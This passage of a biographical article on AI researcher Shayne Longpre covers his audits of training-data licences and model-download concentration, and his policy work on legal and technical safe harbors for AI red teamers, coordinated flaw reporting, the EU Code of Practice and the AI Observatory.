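The researchers compared these sites with 1,000 logged ChatGPT conversations to test whether chatbots compete with the sites. News made up nearly 40% of the text from the largest C4 sources, but fewer than 1% of the conversations were about news. In more than 30% of the conversations, users asked for creative writing. This is only weak evidence that publishers have little to fear, because the conversations came from a free service on Hugging Face, whose users are probably more technical than most, and the models behind it could not look up the day's news.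 Longpre and colleagues warn against using the result to support a fair use defence.

They propose letting websites specify how others may use a page, rather than who may collect it. A newspaper could then allow search engines and university researchers but refuse commercial AI training. If crawlers obeyed, this would address much of the publishers' objection without closing the archives.

Since then, companies have put more effort into enforcement and payment. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its network. Its servers refuse the request, so the block does not depend on crawlers complying voluntarily. Cloudflare also began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site charge crawlers for each page. In September 2025 Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed Really Simple Licensing, which lets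 sites state licence terms and prices through robots.txt. This comes closer to what Longpre had asked for, because a site can set different terms for different uses. But large AI companies can pay more easily than university laboratories, so researchers will still depend on websites letting them in free.

### Speech and video

The Initiative next extended its licence audit to speech and video. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. This time the annotators, AI researchers who knew the relevant field, also recorded the terms of the websites and AI models that the content came from. The table measures text in tokens, and speech and video in hours.

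| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content under a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

A developer who checked only the licences would conclude that most of this material was free for commercial use. The last row probably overstates the restrictions, since one restricted source is enough to mark a whole dataset. For example, a large text dataset with a few answers from an OpenAI model would count as entirely restricted.

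For speech and video the usual cause is YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos whose makers chose a permissive licence. They let Google, which owns YouTube, use the videos for the platform's business, which may include training models. The paper leaves open whether the terms are enforceable, but if courts enforce such terms, Google will have a large advantage over universities and smaller developers.

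Longpre and colleagues also studied whether efforts to represent more of the world in datasets had worked. By 2024 the datasets covered 608 languages, and their creators worked for organisations in 67 countries. But organisations in Africa and South America had produced less than 0.2% of each type of content, while those in North America and Europe had produced 93% of the text.

The team measured the imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every country contributes equally and approaches 1 if a single country contributes everything. Across the countries of the datasets' creators, it was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant improvement since 2013. Large multilingual projects such as Aya had added many languages, but most new datasets still covered only one. The team located each organisation by its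 headquarters and left out private datasets, so the figures are an imperfect guide to the data companies train their models on.

### Economies of Open Intelligence

Longpre's next large study with the Initiative, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), tracked downloads of finished models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It returned to the subject of his antitrust articles, the concentration of economic power. Longpre led the project with Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, and the company's internal records gave the team weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

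Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches models automatically. The popular program vLLM, for example, downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers run routine tests. The team counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most comparisons, it also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, assuming that later ones come mainly from old software.

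Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups began adapting Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The researchers measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is used in competition law and adds up the squares of all market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and a market split equally among four developers scores 0.25. Concentration declined for several years and began to rise again in 2025, this time around Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, accounted for 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

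Chinese organisations together had 17.1% of those downloads and American ones 15.8%, the first time China had led. The comparison leaves out individual developers, who accounted for 34% and whose countries the team did not record to protect their privacy, and international or online groups, which made up 24%. Many of these groups compress or convert other developers' models to run on ordinary computers instead of training models from scratch, and three of them accounted for over 22% of downloads.

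The study also bears on the Initiative's original purpose, because outside auditors have no list of datasets to start from for a growing share of popular models. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. To obtain these percentages, paid annotators examined by hand the 200 most downloaded models of each week, which account for about half of all downloads.

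## Independent testing of AI systems, public role and the move to Anthropic, 2023–2026

While the Data Provenance Initiative was auditing the data used to train AI models, Longpre also began working on how outsiders can examine the finished models. Third-party evaluation is testing by people who do not work for a system's developer. It includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, a red teamer might check whether a chatbot will write hate speech and report it if it does.

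In 2023 Longpre co-authored the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. On average, the companies met only 25% of its criteria on testing and on enforcing their own rules. He then worked with four of his co-authors, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and Percy Liang of Stanford and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, on a proposal to protect outside testers.

### Why testers feared for their accounts

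The proposal appeared on 5 March 2024. Its 23 authors also included Arvind Narayanan and Peter Henderson of Princeton, and Longpre's adviser, Sandy Pentland. As Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, AI companies' terms forbid users to produce harmful material such as hate speech or misinformation. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will produce hate speech has to request it, which breaks the same rule, and the company may then close the researcher's account or even sue.

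Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but one case was already public. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, and the money lost this way soon reaches hundreds of dollars.

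The evidence on lawsuits was less direct. Companies had used anti-hacking law against security researchers. OpenAI had also asked a court to dismiss part of *The New York Times*'s copyright case against it, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

Researchers told the team that they chose safer topics, shared results only with close contacts, or waited to see what happened to others first. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama 2, because they could run it on their own computers, where no one could suspend them. These accounts came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that the accounts leave out anyone who had given up on such research, so they cannot show how common the problem was.

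Several companies already promised not to punish people who reported security holes, such as a way into someone else's account. These promises usually did not cover other faults, such as biased or dangerous answers. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but they chose the participants themselves and often did not tell applicants they had been rejected.

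### Two kinds of safe harbor

A safe harbor is a commitment not to sue researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules, or not to suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make each commitment separately, because a company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account.

- **Legal safe harbor.** The company promises not to sue. In the United States this mainly concerns two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The promise would not prevent criminal prosecution. Producing some kinds of image is a crime whatever the purpose, so the paper asks governments to set rules for testing of that sort.
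- **Technical safe harbor.** The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them access, and would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to share this control could instead offer a transparent appeals process.

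In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days.

To address the concern that people with bad intentions could claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on what a person did, judged afterwards. Someone who broke the law, or who found a dangerous flaw and never reported it, could not claim protection.

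This is a good answer for lawsuits, which always come after the event, but a less convincing one for suspensions, because a company may need to cut off a user who seems to be seeking dangerous information before anyone can review the case. The paper concedes that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but would bring back some of the gatekeeping the authors wanted to end.

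An open letter published with the paper asked companies for both kinds of protection. It focused on their proprietary models, particularly those with millions of users, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's launch post, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. By Longpre's count, 350 researchers had signed the letter by 17 April 2024. Before publication, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor beyond security research to include "academic model safety research", though according to the paper it was unclear exactly what this covered.

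### The copyright hearing

Longpre gave that count at a hearing of the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years. A petitioner had asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and Longpre spoke in support of a group of academic researchers who wanted a broader one. He told officials that fear of liability was discouraging useful research, according to the transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). He also argued against limiting the exemption to generative AI, because facial recognition systems need testing for bias too.

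Steven Englund, who represented film, music, news and video game trade groups, objected that an exemption for all AI would extend to DVD players and streaming services. He added that testers who exceeded usage limits might take capacity from other customers. Longpre replied that the researchers he had spoken to paid for their accounts and used the systems normally.

Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group, said that a company cannot tell an unannounced tester from a malicious hacker and is right to block both. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which supported the exemption, answered that companies could still block anyone. The exemption would protect researchers only from liability under section 1201.

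That answer also showed that the exemption would do little to prevent account suspensions. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. She wrote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the research would probably count as fair use, but that the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. In support, she quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

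Perlmutter also found that the testing methods described to her probably did not violate section 1201. For instance, opening a new account after a suspension may break a company's terms, but she did not consider it the kind of circumvention the law bans. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

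The researchers did not get the exemption, but they gained some reassurance about the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other testing methods may still violate section 1201 and that researchers still risk liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, had supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

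### Reporting flaws

A safe harbor protects people while they test, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on what they find. Longpre addressed this problem in "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", published in March 2025. He and Ruth Appel of Stanford were joint first authors, and Liang was the senior author. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), testers either emailed a company privately and heard nothing more, or publicised the flaw on social media. Neither approach ensured that the company fixed it.

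Software companies have handled security bugs more systematically for years, and some pay outsiders to find them. The paper adapts these practices to AI. An invented case shows how the system would work:

1. A pharmacist notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of two common medicines. She completes a standard flaw report, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce the answer and judge how urgent the problem is.
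2. The developer has a disclosure programme, a published procedure for receiving such reports. It promises not to sue her or close her account if she has followed its rules, and it may pay her a reward.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center sends the report to other affected developers. Models trained on similar data or built in similar ways often have the same flaws, so other chatbots may be giving the same advice.
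4. The centre keeps a public record of the flaw and of what each developer has done about it.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds a checklist to help testers do their research and reporting responsibly.

The fourth step is the most ambitious. At present, a company can ignore a private email without consequence, whereas a public record would show that it had done nothing. But if the record were published too early, malicious users could learn about a flaw that some developers had not yet fixed. AI flaws can also be harder to define than security bugs. Most engineers would agree that a stolen password is a problem, but they may disagree about whether an answer is biased, or how often a chatbot has to make an error before it counts as a flaw.

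The centre would also need funding and the cooperation of competing companies. Longpre said in April 2025 that the proposal "can't just be a framework on paper". At the time, the team was planning a prototype website for submitting reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

### The EU Code of Practice

The MIT Media Lab credits Longpre's work with helping to shape "the EU AI Act's red-teaming protections". The protections closest to his proposals are in Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*.

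Companies that sign this chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models once these are on the market, except those that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, others. They also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This promise closely resembles the two safe harbors in the 2024 paper, and its conditions are similar. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Normally the company cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, less than half the 90 days the paper describes as usual.

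However, the Code protects fewer people than Longpre had proposed. His legal safe harbor would cover anyone who followed the rules. Under the Code, the companies choose the evaluators, though they have to publish their selection criteria. The chapter also applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies.

Measure 3.5 cites no research, so the text alone cannot confirm that Longpre influenced it, but he had connections to the people who wrote it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Yoshua Bengio as chair of one working group and Anka Reuel as a vice-chair of another. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks, and Longpre was in the writing group for its January 2025 edition. Reuel later led a project with Longpre. Influence is therefore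 plausible, but the drafters could also have taken similar rules directly from cybersecurity, as Longpre and colleagues had done.

### Public role

Longpre posts on X as @ShayneRedford and has a Bluesky account. He often explains his research to general audiences in articles, talks and interviews. When the safe harbor paper came out in March 2024, he and seven of his co-authors summarised it in a blog post, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, and invited readers to sign the open letter. *The Washington Post* covered the campaign.

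In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published that October, Longpre (2024) emphasised that companies keep changing their models after release and that people keep finding new uses for them. Tests done before release can therefore miss problems that appear later. In March 2025 he promoted the flaw-reporting proposal in the press. "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West," he said in the MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, referring partly to people who use social media to share ways of breaking AI safeguards.

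### The AI Observatory

In August 2026 Longpre and Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, launched the AI Observatory, a public platform for studying how people use chatbots. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on chatbot use but choose which data to release. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Reuel told the journalist Eileen Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*.

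The Observatory's team combined seven datasets that earlier researchers had collected with users' consent. Together they contain 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The conversations average between three and four exchanges, each a user's message and the reply.

The team found differences in how people used different companies' chatbots, and even different models from the same company, that the companies' own reports tended to miss. Because "no single company report tells the whole story," as Longpre put it, a policymaker who relied on one could get a misleading picture of how people use AI in general.

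The Observatory's data also has weaknesses. People who agree to share their conversations may use chatbots differently from those who don't, and they may avoid private subjects. The collection averages only about 470 conversations per model, too few to reveal much about rare uses. Companies can analyze far more conversations, but outsiders cannot check their results. The Observatory is therefore more useful for testing companies' claims than for replacing their reports.

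### The award and Anthropic

In September 2026 *MIT Technology Review* named Longpre one of its Innovators Under 35, in the artificial intelligence category. The magazine chose the year's honourees from more than 550 nominations. In its announcement, the MIT Media Lab cited his audits of training data and his advocacy for independent researchers, and said he was now at Anthropic. It did not give his role or start date.

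Longpre had urged Anthropic, among other companies, to change. The safe harbor paper criticised it for reserving the right to decide alone who was testing in good faith, and listed it among the companies that had suspended researchers' accounts. The AI Observatory, launched weeks before the award, was partly a response to usage reports like Anthropic's. As an Anthropic employee, Longpre can no longer act as a third-party evaluator of the company's models.
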